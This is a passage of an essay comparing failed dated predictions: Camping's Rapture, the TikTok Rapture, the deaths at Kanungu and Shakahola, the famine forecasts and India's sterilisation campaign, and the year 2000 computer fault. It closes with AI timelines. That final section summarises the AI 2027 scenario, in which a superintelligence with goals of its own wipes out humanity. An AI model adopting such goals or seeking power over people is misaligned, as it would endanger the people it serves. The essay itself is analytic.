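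Augenblick and colleagues interpret these choices with a model based on Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is worthwhile even if God is unlikely to exist, because the possible reward is infinite. In their model, people have a demand for beliefs, much as they do for goods, and may stop acting on a belief if doing so becomes expensive enough. Each increase in the later payment raised the amount of money followers gave up by acting as though the world would end. Followers hardly responded to the increases, and the economists concluded that the followers' beliefs were extreme and sincere.

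Pascal's reasoning also suggests why the 99 percent figure may be too high. Camping taught that only God's chosen people would be taken up. A follower with private doubts might have felt that accepting money payable in June was a sign that she was not one of them, and $500 is very little compared with eternity. She might also have wanted the researchers to see her faith, as some Millerite farmers had wanted their neighbours to see their unharvested crops. Either way, she could have turned down the $500 while being much less than 99 percent sure of the date. The people who agreed to take part may also have been more committed than the average listener.

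Still, the followers were doing more than repeating what Camping had taught them, since their choice cost them real money when the world didn't end. That makes the experiment better evidence of belief than a profession of faith or a billboard. Some people who disagree about AI timelines have made bets on the same principle, in which the believer receives money first and repays more if the world doesn't end.

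### From "beyond the shadow of a doubt" to "sinful"

After 21 May passed, Camping said he was "flabbergasted". Two days later he announced that the day had brought an invisible judgement, and that the physical Rapture would come on 21 October, when the universe would end. He said God had likewise judged the churches in September 1994, his earlier date, so all his predictions had come true. This was what Melton calls spiritualization, but Camping also set a new date, so he could be plainly wrong again within five months.

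A reporter asked whether Family Radio would return the donations it had received for publicity. "We're not at the end," Camping replied. "Why would we return it?" But he stopped the campaign and had the billboards taken down, because he believed that God had finished choosing whom to save and that warning people was now pointless. Ending the campaign was the opposite of what Festinger's theory predicts, and it probably made the October date much less costly than the May one.

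On 16 October, five days before the new date, Camping admitted to an interviewer that he did not know when the end would come. The following March he wrote to listeners that he had been mistaken, that trying to set a date was "sinful", and that his critics had been right to cite Jesus's words about the day and the hour. This admission went further than Miller's and came much sooner than the Watch Tower Society's, but the Martinez family and Fitzpatrick had already spent their savings.

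### The TikTok Rapture of September 2025

In June 2025 Joshua Mhlakela, a South African Christian, said in an online interview that the Rapture would happen on 23 or 24 September. He said Jesus had told him this in a vision. Those days fell on Rosh Hashanah, the Jewish new year, which some Christians connect with Christ's return through the same kind of reasoning that Samuel Snow applied to the Day of Atonement. The prediction spread on TikTok under #RaptureTok, which appeared on about 300,000 posts.

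When nothing happened, Mhlakela said he should have used the older Julian calendar, and he moved the Rapture to 6, 7 or 8 October. The Julian calendar is now thirteen days behind the ordinary one, so its 23 September falls on 6 October. The Rapture did not happen on any of the new dates either.

The prediction, the new date and the scale of the attention are well documented, but the losses are not. People posted that they had sold their cars or possessions, left their jobs or written notes for those who would stay behind, and one said they had already sold a house. Press coverage mostly repeated these posts, and no reporter seems to have confirmed a sale or a resignation with a buyer, an employer or a public record. The 300,000 posts are not a count of believers either, because many were jokes.

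Some of the accounts may well be true, since people did all of these things in 1992 and 2011. But someone can post about selling a car without selling one, and the post may attract a large audience, whereas a Family Radio follower who chose $5 gave up the chance of $500. The posts could also understate the harm. Someone who had quietly sold a car or left a job and was ashamed of it by 25 September had little reason to post about it on TikTok.

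## End dates followed by mass deaths: Kanungu in 2000 and Shakahola in 2023

Police dug up hundreds of bodies in two African cases, so the losses there are beyond doubt, unlike those over the TikTok Rapture. But it is hard to establish what part a predicted date played in the deaths. Members of a Ugandan movement died in a fire at Kanungu on 17 March 2000, eleven weeks after the day they had reportedly expected the world to end. In Kenya's Shakahola forest, followers of the preacher Paul Mackenzie starved to death by 2023 to meet Jesus before the end came. Many of the dead in both places were children, who had not chosen to join, sell anything or fast.

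### A movement that held its members' property

The Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God broke away from the Catholic Church in south-western Uganda. Credonia Mwerinde, a shopkeeper who brewed banana beer, said the Virgin Mary appeared to her. In 1989 she told Joseph Kibweteere, a Catholic lay preacher, that the Virgin wanted him to take Mwerinde in, and they founded the movement together. They taught that people had abandoned the Ten Commandments and that God would soon punish the world for it. AIDS was already killing large numbers of people in the region, which could have looked to many families like such a punishment.

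New members typically sold their land and belongings, gave the money to the leaders and moved into one of the movement's compounds. They farmed together, fasted often and ate what the leaders provided. Much of the time they communicated by signs, because talking might lead them to break a commandment. Leaders also moved people between houses in different districts, so relatives could lose touch with a member for months without suspecting anything worse. The Ugandan press reported that officials closed the movement's camp in 1998 over unsanitary conditions and child labour, but then allowed it to reopen.

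According to most accounts, the movement expected the world to end on 31 December 1999. These accounts rely largely on what relatives, neighbours and former members told reporters after the fire. The movement's own book, *A Timely Message from Heaven*, puts the end a year later. It says that no year 2001 will follow the year 2000, and that a new generation will start again from year one. The leaders may have preached an earlier date than they printed, or members may have confused the two dates, as many people did with the millennium. The difference matters because the usual explanation of the deaths assumes that the prophecy had already failed.

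According to that explanation, members who had sold everything began asking for their money back in January 2000. The leaders could not or would not repay them, and announced that the Virgin would come for the faithful in March. Members sold their remaining goods cheaply, said goodbye to neighbours and held a feast. On 17 March, several hundred of them gathered in a building at the Kanungu headquarters and died when it burned.

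### Why the counts for Kanungu differ

Police at first treated the fire as a mass suicide. They changed their minds when they searched the movement's other properties. *Apocalypse in Uganda* (Mayer, 2005) records that investigators exhumed 444 bodies at four places. These people had died weeks or more before the fire.

The usual total is 778. Subtracting the 444 leaves 334 for Kanungu itself, which agrees with early police estimates of a little over 300 dead in the fire. A later estimate put the dead in the fire at about 530, which would bring the total to roughly 970. The remains were hard to tell apart and workers buried them within days, so nobody could recount them. There was also no reliable membership list to check against. The count of exhumed bodies is more reliable, but police stopped searching without being sure they had found every grave.

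### Murder, suicide or a deceived congregation

Ugandan officials concluded that the leaders had murdered their followers. The graves are the main evidence, because it is hard to see how several hundred people could have killed themselves and been buried by others without anyone raising the alarm. Demands for repayment would have given the leaders a motive, and the rule of silence would have helped them hide the killings.

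The repayment theory has weaknesses. Reporters described many of the exhumed bodies as women and children, who were less likely than men to have owned land or to demand repayment for it. The leaders might have killed whole families to silence one member, but nobody has shown that the dead belonged to families that had complained. The timing is also uncertain, because anyone who died before January 2000 cannot have died because the prophecy had failed, and hurried field examinations could not date most of the deaths precisely enough to tell whether they came before or after.

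The anthropologist Vokes, who spent eight years on the case, makes the best-known challenge to the official view in *Ghosts of Kanungu*. He doubts that the bodies in the graves were evidence of mass murder. He suggests that many of these people had died of disease, probably in a malaria epidemic that spread through crowded houses, and he regards the fire as closer to a collective suicide. He also plays down the end date. In his account, the movement grew out of Nyabingi, an older spirit cult that people, especially women, turned to for help with infertility and other misfortunes. The movement then absorbed Catholic devotion to Mary and literature from Marian groups abroad.

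Disease could explain why so many of the buried were women and children, and why the deaths seem to have been spread over time. But the movement would have needed a strong reason to hide several hundred deaths from relatives and officials, and malaria is not an obvious one. Without better post-mortems, neither explanation can account for all four sites.

The fire may have been part murder and part suicide. The farewells and the feast show that people expected to leave, but someone who expected the Virgin Mary to carry her to heaven had not agreed to burn. Some adults may have known they would die, while others came expecting to be rescued. The children could not have consented, whatever the adults knew. Reports that someone had sealed the building suggest that the organisers did not trust everyone to stay.

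No court ever tested the evidence. Police issued warrants for the leaders, but nobody knows whether they died in the fire or escaped, and in 2014 police said they had reports that Kibweteere was hiding in Malawi. The government appointed a judicial commission of inquiry, which never did its work because it lacked money. The Uganda Human Rights Commission published a report in 2002 that treated the deaths as a massacre, but it could not replace a criminal investigation. Writers have offered broader explanations, but Katumusiime (2023), in *Beyond Religio-Cultural Violence*, objects that many of them make the violence look like the natural result of the region's ethnic and religious traditions. He places the movement in its political history instead. His objection is partly persuasive, since millions of Ugandans shared those traditions without joining such a movement.

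### What Mackenzie taught

The evidence about Shakahola is much better, because Kenyan courts spent more than two years hearing it. Mackenzie founded the Good News International Church in 2003. It attracted thousands of people to branches in Nairobi and along the coast, according to Arab News' *Kenyan starvation cult leader guilty of 123 manslaughter deaths*. He claimed to have closed it in 2019. From about 2020 his followers moved to an 800-acre ranch in the forest, where they lived in villages named after places in the Bible.

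Mackenzie preached against schooling, modern medicine, vaccination and government identity documents. Kenyans.co.ke reported that a Senate inquiry linked him to two Australian preachers accused of calling a national identity scheme "the mark of the beast", which the Book of Revelation associates with the last days. People who accepted these teachings gave up ordinary life well before anyone asked them to fast. Radio Generation's *High Court declares Mackenzie’s Good News International Church a doomsday cult* (2026) summarises testimony that followers left their jobs, took their children out of school and sold their homes. One follower had been a police officer for seven years.

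Prosecutors alleged that Mackenzie then told his followers to fast to death so that they would meet Jesus before the world ended. Children were to die first, then women, then men, and Mackenzie last. He denied forcing anyone to fast. His co-accused said they had gone to the forest to buy land and had fasted voluntarily.

Newspapers reported in 2023 that he had predicted the world would end on 15 April that year. The findings that the press reported from the 2026 judgments rest on his instructions and the sequence of deaths, not on any date. The prediction is therefore best treated as an allegation, whereas three courts have found that he directed or taught people to fast until they died.

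### What the courts had decided by the end of November 2026

Prosecutors divided the deaths and the other offences among several courts, which reached verdicts within six weeks of one another.

| Case against Mackenzie | Finding | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High Court, Mombasa | Guilty of murdering 190 children and one adult (19 October) | Sentenced to 200 years |
| Children's Court, Tononoka | Guilty of child cruelty and assault, acquitted of child torture (25 November) | Sentence due 17 December |
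| Shanzu Law Courts | Guilty on five counts, including radicalisation and facilitating a terrorist act (26 November) | Not yet sentenced; next directions due 25 January 2027 |
| Magistrate's court, Mombasa | Guilty of the manslaughter of 123 followers (27 November) | Not yet sentenced; his lawyer plans to appeal |
| Deaths at nearby Kwa Binzaro | None | On trial |

Mackenzie's 200-year sentence consists of 100 years for murder by starvation and 100 for direct homicide, according to The National's *Kenyan death cult leader sentenced to 200 years in prison* (2026). The Kwa Binzaro case concerns bodies found in 2025, when he was already in custody. The Standard's *Court to rule on Makenzi's child torture, radicalisation and manslaughter charges* reports 52 deaths and says prosecutors accuse him of organising the killings from prison, though no court has ruled on that accusation.

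The central question in the murder trial was whether the victims had chosen to fast. Justice Diana Kavedza rejected the defence's claim that they had, observing that in a real fast a person can decide to stop. Pulse Kenya's *Shakahola Cult Horror* recounts testimony from people who were brought back after trying to escape or kept from reaching water. The judge found that leaders had used violence to keep people fasting. Of the 191 victims in her case, 183 had starved and eight, all children, had died from direct violence.

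The adults' deaths were harder to classify, as the manslaughter verdicts reflect. Freedom Bunker's *Children First, Then Women, Then Men* (2026), which relies heavily on prosecutors' statements, says that ten of Mackenzie's co-accused were guilty of taking part in a suicide pact with adult victims. The court also acquitted 60 people charged alongside the organisers, although prosecutors intend to appeal. So the courts did not have to classify all the Shakahola deaths as either murder or suicide, as writers on Kanungu have often tried to do with the deaths there. Some adults had probably agreed to die, and some of them had helped to starve children who had not agreed to die.

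Kenyan Digest's *Mombasa Court Convicts Paul Mackenzie of Manslaughter for 123 Deaths* (2026) reports that the magistrate acquitted Mackenzie over 115 other deaths. Together, the two figures account for all 238 victims listed by prosecutors. Pathologists could not establish a cause of death for 86 of the 238, whose remains were mostly skeletons, and a criminal court has to be sure of each count. The acquittals therefore don't show that the 115 people died naturally.

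### How many of the dead were children

When the Senate set up its inquiry in 2023, the known death toll at Shakahola was a little over 95. The Kenya National Commission on Human Rights put it at 429 the following year, and later press estimates approach 500. Searchers kept finding graves, relatives reported hundreds of people missing, and some reports include suspected victims as well as recovered bodies.

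The criminal charges give a rough estimate of the share of the dead who were children. The murder case covered 191 victims, all but one of them children, and the manslaughter case covered 238, for a total of 429. allAfrica's *Kenyan Starvation Cult Leader Convicted Over Further 123 Deaths* (2026) describes the manslaughter victims as adults. If all 238 were adults, children were 44 percent of the dead, and if some were minors, the share was higher. The 44 percent figure may also be too low because some children's remains are still missing. Kavedza gave the missing remains as one reason for keeping the convicts alive, since they might still tell families where to look.

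Several of those she sentenced had imposed the fast on their own children, and some had lost more than one child. According to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), she refused to reduce these parents' sentences because of their grief, since their own crimes had caused it. She also noted that most of the convicts denied responsibility and still held the beliefs behind the killings.

This fits the theory of cognitive dissonance, since a parent who stopped believing would have to accept that a child had died for nothing. Having the children die first may therefore have made it harder for their parents to stop. But these parents may have been the firmest believers to begin with, and people awaiting sentence have legal reasons to deny responsibility. Kavedza rejected the death penalty partly because some of the parents saw death as the way to heaven and to their children, so an execution might look like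 a reward.

### The warnings before April 2023

Police had arrested Mackenzie twice before the arrest that ended the killings. The second time, in March 2023, they arrested him over the deaths of two children from starvation and suffocation. A magistrate in Malindi released him on bail of 10,000 shillings, about $75. The Senate committee concluded that he then intensified his orders to starve, according to The Standard's *How Makenzi's deceptive tactics lured followers*. Police began recovering bodies in April, after a rights group alerted them.

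The committee recommended disciplinary action against 11 security officers, according to Citizen Digital's *Shakahola probe*. The human rights commission also blamed local security officials for failing to act on the information they had. The signs look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time, since many churches distrust hospitals or pray for the end of the world. But the deaths of two children gave officials reason to check whether the other children on the ranch were eating, and they could have done so without judging whether Mackenzie's theology was dangerous.

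### How much the date contributed

Catherine Wessinger, a historian of religion, compared such disasters in *How the Millennium Comes Violently* (2000). She argues that whether a group that expects a catastrophe becomes violent depends on its "ultimate concern", the goal its members value above everything else, including their lives, and on whether that goal seems to be slipping away. She separates groups that outsiders attack, such as the Branch Davidians at Waco, Texas, in 1993, from revolutionary groups that try to overthrow a government. In a third type, which she calls fragile, the leader has usually created part of the problem, often by promising something impossible, and members turn to violence to save the goal when internal failure and outside opposition threaten it together.

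A date can make a group fragile, because it commits the leader to a promise that everyone can check. If Kanungu's members did demand their money in January 2000, their movement fits this pattern well. A date can also have a more practical effect, since an appointment with the Virgin in March would have brought people from scattered compounds into one building on one day. If Vokes's account is right, the date served at most to gather people in this way.

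Neither effect is enough to cause mass deaths. The Dami Mission's followers had also given up their homes for a date that failed, but no mass deaths followed. Most of them had been living in cities where relatives and police could reach them, and their pastor was in jail. Mass deaths can also happen without a date. More than 900 people died in 1978 at Jonestown, an isolated settlement in Guyana whose leader had not set a date for the end of the world. As at Shakahola, people there depended on the leadership for food and could not easily leave.

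At Shakahola the date can explain even less. The manslaughter charges go back to January 2021, so a prediction for April 2023 could not have caused the first deaths. It might have hurried the later ones, but Mackenzie was arrested and released in the same few weeks, which could also have led him to speed up the fasting. Control of food and movement explains more, particularly for the children, who would not have died merely because their parents believed the world would end in April.

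Mackenzie's teaching was also harder to disprove than an ordinary end date. Camping's followers could see on 22 May 2011 that they were still on earth. Mackenzie promised that believers would meet Jesus by dying, which no living follower could check. The court heard that the community called burials weddings and said that the dead had reached their goal. Followers could therefore count each death as a success, whereas a missed date would at least have given the survivors a reason to stop.

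Wessinger's work has often served to warn police that force or threats can convince a frightened group that its persecution has begun. Shakahola shows the danger of drawing too simple a lesson from Waco. Officials arrested Mackenzie and then sent him back, which gave him a grievance and left him in charge of the food. They could have got the children out without storming the ranch or arguing about the end of the world, and the deaths of two children in March had given them legal grounds to try.

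## Two secular deadlines: famine in the 1970s and the year 2000 computer fault

In 1967 and 1968, two American books predicted mass famine in the 1970s. In the 1990s, programmers warned that many computers would misread the year 2000. Both predictions were secular, and governments and companies made most of the important decisions about how to respond. When the Millerites left their crops to rot, the loss was their own, but a government that acts on a forecast can harm other people. Some writers say this happened in India, where the state sterilised millions of men in 1976. Neither disaster arrived on the scale people had feared. The famine forecasts were plainly wrong, but the computer warning is harder to judge, because organisations spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs before the date.

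### The Paddocks' list and Ehrlich's arithmetic

William Paddock, an agronomist, and his brother Paul, a retired diplomat, predicted in *Famine 1975!* (1967) that the populations of poor countries would outgrow their harvests by about 1975. They expected the United States to have some spare grain, but not enough for everyone, so it would have to decide which countries to feed.

The brothers proposed sorting hungry countries by triage, the method used for wounded soldiers when medicine is short. Time's *What to Do* explained in the 1970s that doctors first treat those who will live with treatment and probably die without it, and leave those they cannot save until last. According to the PorPor Books Blog, the Paddocks judged India, Egypt and Haiti beyond saving and would have sent them nothing. They thought the Gambia and Libya, the "walking wounded", could manage without immediate help. Pakistan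 and Tunisia would get American food, partly because they had made some effort to control population growth.

The Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich sounded even more certain in *The Population Bomb* (1968), which began, "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." In the first edition he wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and in the 1971 revision he changed this to "the 1970s and 1980s". He expected at least ten million people, most of them children, to die each year during the 1970s, and called that a "mere handful" compared with the deaths that would follow by the end of the century.

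Ehrlich's argument relied on compound growth. If a country has 30 births and 10 deaths a year for every thousand people, its population grows by 2 percent a year. At that rate it doubles in about 35 years, because each year's additions have children too. The populations of many poor countries were doubling in 20 to 35 years. These countries would need twice the food, roads and doctors in that time to keep living standards from falling, and Ehrlich wrote that their food production was falling further behind population growth every year.

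Such growth must stop eventually. Ehrlich illustrated this by continuing the 35-year doubling for 900 years, which would put about a hundred people on every square yard of the earth's surface. But when food will run out also depends on how fast harvests can grow, and Ehrlich judged that they could not grow fast enough. He dismissed 900 years as too far off to matter and wrote that the next nine years would "probably tell the story".

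Paul Ehrlich wanted population control in the United States, by compulsion if voluntary methods failed. According to an encyclopedia article on his book *The Population Bomb*, he praised the Paddocks' "courage and foresight" in proposing triage.

Others were appalled by triage. The Press' *'Leave poorest to starve' argued* (1975) quotes a Dr Barraclough, who called triage "unsavoury rubbish" with about as much theoretical justification as the Nazis' "final solution". He pointed out that France had about as little arable land per person as India, but fed itself and exported a surplus. Alan Berg of the World Bank also drafted a reply, but in *Fear of Trying* (1975) he agreed that warning signs about food and population had been visible for at least a decade.

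Barraclough's example shows the proposal's main weakness. Triage makes sense when supplies are fixed, as they are for a surgeon during a battle. But if India could grow much more food, helping it through a few bad years might save it permanently, and refusing would kill people who could have survived. The Paddocks' policy was safe only if they were right about the size and length of the shortage. The United States never adopted their list.

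### Why the famines did not come as predicted

For a few years the forecasts looked plausible. Time reported in the 1970s that famine was rampant in Ethiopia and across the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, and that one poor harvest could bring massive hunger to India. But the world's death rate, which Ehrlich had expected to rise substantially, fell from 13 per thousand in 1965–74 to 10 per thousand in 1985–90. According to EncycloReader, famine deaths began to fall sharply in the 1970s, when he had expected them to soar.

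The population did grow roughly as Ehrlich feared, and has more than doubled since he wrote. Over the same period, calories per person rose by 24 percent, so the total food supply grew about two and a half times. Much of the increase came from new varieties of wheat and rice that gave far higher yields when farmers had fertiliser and irrigation. India, which the Paddocks had considered beyond help, roughly doubled its wheat harvest between the mid-1960s and the early 1970s. Ehrlich had also written that there was "no sign" of poor countries moving towards smaller families, but the world's population growth rate peaked at about the time his book came out.

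The forecasts also treated famine as simply a shortage of food relative to population. In his London Review of Books article *The Nazis used it, we use it*, famine researcher Alex de Waal blames recent famines mainly on wars that destroy farms and markets and on armies that deliberately block aid. If he is right, the size or growth of a country's population does not determine whether it has a famine.

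Ehrlich did not accept that he had been wrong in substance. In *The Population Bomb Revisited*, Ehrlich and Ehrlich (2009) argued that the original book's basic message had become even more important. He also suggested that year that 200 to 300 million people had died of hunger since 1968. Nobody can check this, because the United Nations keeps no official count. Even if correct, the figure averages about five to seven million deaths a year, well below the minimum of ten million a year he forecast for the 1970s, although the population had grown much larger.

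HumanProgress (2023), in a polemic that likens Ehrlich to people who warn about AI, reports that he still thought he had been wrong only about the dates. Miller said much the same in 1845. But Ehrlich's case for harsh measures depended on the dates. If the shortage might be fifty years away, there was time to breed better crops and offer people contraception, and there was much less reason to abandon a country or compel anyone.

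### Sterilisation in India, 1976–77

In June 1975 India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency and suspended many civil liberties. The emergency lasted until March 1977. Her son Sanjay, who held no government post, pushed hard for population control. Singh and Vincent (2026), in *Coercive Policies and the Persistence of Violence*, describe a sterilisation campaign that began in April 1976, ran for ten months and mainly targeted men. Coercion varied widely between districts. The government aimed the campaign at families with three or more children, but officials also imposed it on many with two.

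According to Outlook India's *Change the Mood*, about 6.2 million men had vasectomies in one year and thousands of people died after botched operations, though the official inquiry after the Emergency recorded 1,774 deaths. One estimate for Delhi alone is 161,000 sterilisations. These totals don't show how many people the state forced, because it also offered rewards and some men would have agreed anyway. But men who had the operation to keep a job or get a loan weren't choosing freely either.

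HumanProgress blames Ehrlich for forced sterilisation and the one-child policy, claiming that the governments of India and China adopted his ideas. Ehrlich certainly approved of compulsion. In *The Population Bomb*, he wrote that the United States should have supported an Indian minister's proposal to sterilise every man with three or more children, and offered helicopters and surgical instruments. But the passage also shows that the proposal was circulating in the Indian government before his book appeared.

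The case against foreign governments and institutions is much stronger. Scroll.in's *Why is the burden of sterilisation on women in India* describes pressure on Gandhi from the administration of Lyndon Johnson, who left office in January 1969. Johnson's officials saw population growth as a threat to trade and national security, and his government threatened to withhold food aid if India missed its targets. Their alarm was older than Ehrlich's book, so it can't have come from him. Even his title came from a pamphlet that the businessman Hugh Moore had paid for in the 1950s.

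The historian Matthew Connelly traced this foreign involvement in the archives. According to a summary of his *Population Control in India*, consultants from organisations such as the UN and the World Bank fully supported coercive policies, and India became a test case for increasingly extreme measures. Indian History Collective's *The Emergency Package*, drawing on the historian Gyan Prakash, credits Connelly with showing that the effort to limit Indian families began as a global project, decades before the Emergency. Foreign approval was sometimes public. Organiser's *Ford, Rockefeller Foundation cajoled PM Indira Gandhi to commit human rights abuses* (2024) quotes Robert McNamara, the World Bank's president, praising India for moving "at long last" to address its population problem effectively. *Organiser* is a partisan weekly, and the quotation doesn't fully support its headline, because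 McNamara was praising a programme that Gandhi's government was running.

Other historians put more weight on Indian politics. Williams (2014), in *Storming the Citadels of Poverty*, used the official inquiry's records to ask why family planning became so important during the Emergency. She argues that Gandhi had promised to end poverty and that officials already believed economic growth required population control, so sterilisation appealed to them as a technical fix. Indian History Collective adds that much of the Indian elite seems to have feared the country's poor as elites abroad did, and that officials had used coercion before the Emergency.

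These accounts are compatible because they mostly explain different things. Foreign money and advice help explain why India had a large sterilisation programme that a government could suddenly expand, but they are less useful for explaining why it expanded in 1976. Johnson had applied pressure about a decade earlier without producing coercion on that scale. By 1976, however, Gandhi's opponents could no longer easily resist her through the press, the courts or elections.

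The predicted date of the famine probably mattered least. By April 1976, the year the Paddocks had predicted had passed. On Williams's account, officials who thought that large families kept India poor had a reason to sterilise people whether or not a famine was coming. The forecasts helped make foreigners more willing to fund and praise such a programme, but the evidence does not show that India would have avoided the campaign without the forecasts.

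### A date that nobody had to predict

Programmers in the 1950s and 1960s often stored a year as two digits because computer memory was expensive. In an oral history from Columbia Engineering, programmers recall that early databases copied the layout of punched cards, which had few columns to spare. Programmers expected their software to be replaced long before 2000, according to *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a report by the Senate's special committee on the problem. Much of it was still running in the 1990s.

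The fault was easy to demonstrate. To find the age in 1999 of someone born in 1965, a program subtracted 65 from 99 and got 34. In 2000 it would subtract 65 from 00 and get −65. Nobody had to forecast when this would start, and engineers could set a computer's clock forward to see what it did. Some failures would come earlier, in programs that dealt with future dates such as the next financial year. The consulting firm Gartner expected about 35 percent of them during 1999.

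How much damage the fault would do was much less certain. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) recalls fears of power cuts, failed water supplies and lost bank records that would wipe out both savings and debts. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* quotes Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, as saying in June 1998 that he didn't know whether to expect "a bump in the road" or a major worldwide recession.

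The largest unknown was the number of faulty microchips inside other equipment, such as lifts and medical devices. The New York Review of Books put the number of chips at around 50 billion and called it nearly impossible to find out how many would cause trouble. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2 to 3 percent would fail, which would have meant at least a billion failures. By the end of 1999, tests suggested that 0.001 percent would fail, or about 500,000 chips.

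The committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), estimated that the United States had spent about $100 billion, including $8.5 billion by the federal government. Other estimates ran as high as $225 billion for the country, and estimates for the world ranged from $320 billion to $500 billion. They vary so widely partly because organisations had no common way of counting costs. Many assumed a cost of one dollar for each line of code.

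### What failed

The committee found no serious disruption anywhere, but it compiled a long list of smaller faults. A bank's error delayed $50 million in Medicare payments by a day. About 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down, and a ground station for an American intelligence satellite failed. The cash registers at Godiva's shop in New York were down for three hours. The committee could not verify every report or be sure that the date had caused each fault.

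The list probably also leaves out many faults, because nobody had much reason to admit to one. On an official international website, 32 countries reported no incidents, although reliable news services had described some in those countries. The Deseret News article *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* quotes Bennett as saying that many people overseas were too embarrassed to talk about their problems.

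A fault could also do harm without stopping a machine. An article in Gulf Times describes a British program that screened pregnant women for the risk of Down's syndrome. It had worked for a decade, but from January 2000 it miscalculated, and women at high risk were wrongly told that they needed no further tests.

Preparing for the date caused some damage too. Lamonts Apparel, an American chain of 38 department stores, filed for bankruptcy protection and blamed slow sales and the unexpected cost of the repairs. It had spent $10 million on new cash registers and other equipment.

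### Did the repairs avert a disaster?

In *The last word on Y2K* (2000), the economist W. Brian Arthur tells a parable in which the people of a German town pay rat preventers a great deal of money just before the year 1000. No rats appear, and the city fathers complain that the money was wasted. But the town would have seen no rats whether the preventers had succeeded or there had never been any rats, so their absence does not show whether the money was wasted.

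The Senate committee concluded that the effort was justified and the spending necessary. It had spent two years urging people to make the repairs, so it was partly judging its own work. It also relied on evidence from 1998 and early 1999, when the risks of doing nothing looked too serious to accept. That is a fair defence of the decision to make the repairs, but it doesn't show that they averted a disaster.

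John Quiggin, an Australian economist who had called the danger exaggerated before the date, looked for places where people had done little to prepare. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) points to Italy, where the official body in charge first met in February 1999. Its head thought that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the problem was. A British task force advised travellers to stay away from Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks. Yet Italy had no serious trouble, and neither did the many small businesses and schools that had made few preparations. Quiggin concludes that most of the money was wasted, and that organisations should usually have waited for faults to appear before fixing them.

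The committee gave several explanations for the good results abroad. Countries that started late had probably done more in the last two months of 1999 than anyone realised, using tools and information the Americans had developed. Many set their clocks back. Multinational companies had repaired their own systems and pressed their host countries to do the same. Some operators had switched to manual control or kept extra staff on hand. The United States also had more to fix because it had about a quarter of the world's computers.

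Quiggin replies that computers were everywhere in Italy too, and that countries with older systems should have had more trouble. He also asks why Australia spent A$12 billion if borrowing American tools at the last minute worked so well. That is a good argument against Australia's spending, but not against American spending, because somebody had to develop the tools first. He says the large response was confined to English-speaking countries, but the committee cites analysts who believed that Denmark and the Netherlands had spent as much per person as the United States.

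The reports from Italy support parts of both arguments. Court computers in Naples and Venice failed, Bari's central court lost its data for 1999, and twenty small towns had problems. The unrepaired fault was real, but Italians coped with it. Surveys before the date had suggested the same. More than 70 percent of companies said they had already had year 2000 glitches, and the public had noticed almost none of them.

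Waiting for a failure is reasonable for a payroll program, because someone will notice a wrong payslip and correct it, but it is a bad policy for a screening program that produces believable wrong answers, or for any system that could injure people before anyone can repair it. Quiggin favoured vigorous repair of critical systems. He mainly objects to the checking of everything else, and his case on that point is persuasive. In *Y2K*, written twenty-five years after the date, he says he sat on the board of a government body where the instructions for checking equipment covered even the microwave ovens. A software engineer who had worked on pathology laboratories' systems replied that his team had found faults that could have delayed urgent tests for many patients.

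The repairs probably prevented serious harm in some hospitals, utilities and payment systems, but much of the other spending probably achieved very little. It is impossible to say how much, because neither the American nor the Australian government properly studied the costs and benefits. Some of the money also paid for equipment that organisations would have bought a few years later anyway.

Quiggin's explanation for the overspending applies to other warnings too. A manager who skipped the repairs would save some money if all went well, but would face blame and perhaps a lawsuit if anything broke. Repairing everything carried almost no personal risk, because a quiet New Year would look like success. The same incentives discouraged later investigation into whether the spending had been necessary.

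### How the two dates differed

The year 2000 fault had a definite date because its cause was in the programs. Compound population growth is also a real mechanism, but it does not determine when a famine will occur. Ehrlich and the Paddocks predicted dates for famine by extending recent trends in food and population and judging that nobody could change them in time. Farmers and plant breeders then changed the food trend within a few years. People could not delay 1 January 2000, but they could change what their computers did on that day.

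Experts knew when the year 2000 fault would occur, but they were still wrong about how many chips were faulty by a factor of at least 2,000. Another fault is due in January 2038. Many computers count the seconds since the start of 1970 in a format that can't go above 2,147,483,647, or slightly more than 68 years, so the count will overflow that month. The Senate committee expected no widespread problems from the overflow, and one of the programmers who replied to Quiggin was already modifying the systems he worked on to prepare for it.

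## Dated forecasts of transformative AI and what people have done because of them

Programmers knew exactly when the year 2000 fault would occur but disagreed about how much damage it would do, while researchers who forecast AI disagree about both the timing and the damage. Most of these researchers give an AI timeline, a set of probabilities for when transformative AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is AI that matches people across most mental work. Forecasters often summarise a timeline by its median year, the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened.

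One post that readers discussed on the blog Astral Codex Ten gave a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2027, defining AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. That left a 75 percent chance that AGI would take longer. Harold Camping, by contrast, had allowed no chance that Judgment Day would come after 21 May 2011.

### What *AI 2027* forecast

The best-known AI forecast with a year attached is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story of how AI might develop up to the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025.

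In the story, AI companies use their systems to speed up their own research. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, a technical supplement, defines the stages. A superhuman coder does the job of the best human coder on AI research, but faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies. A superhuman AI researcher does the best human researcher's job, also faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. Each kind of system helps to build its successor, so progress keeps accelerating, which AI 2027 calls an intelligence explosion. The story goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027.

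*AI 2027* has two endings. In one, a superintelligence has goals of its own and wipes out humanity around 2030. In the other, engineers get it to do what they intended, and a small group of technology owners and American officials ends up with most of the power. In the post that launched the story, the group described itself as "highly uncertain" and hoped that the story would "rhyme with reality".

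When *AI 2027* came out, none of its authors had a median forecast of 2027. Scott Alexander, a co-author, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was 2027 when the project began in the summer of 2024, but had since moved to 2028. The group kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the single most likely year, and because "it would be annoying to change". Other members, including Alexander, had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as "80th percentile fast", meaning there was about a one in five chance that events would move at least that quickly.

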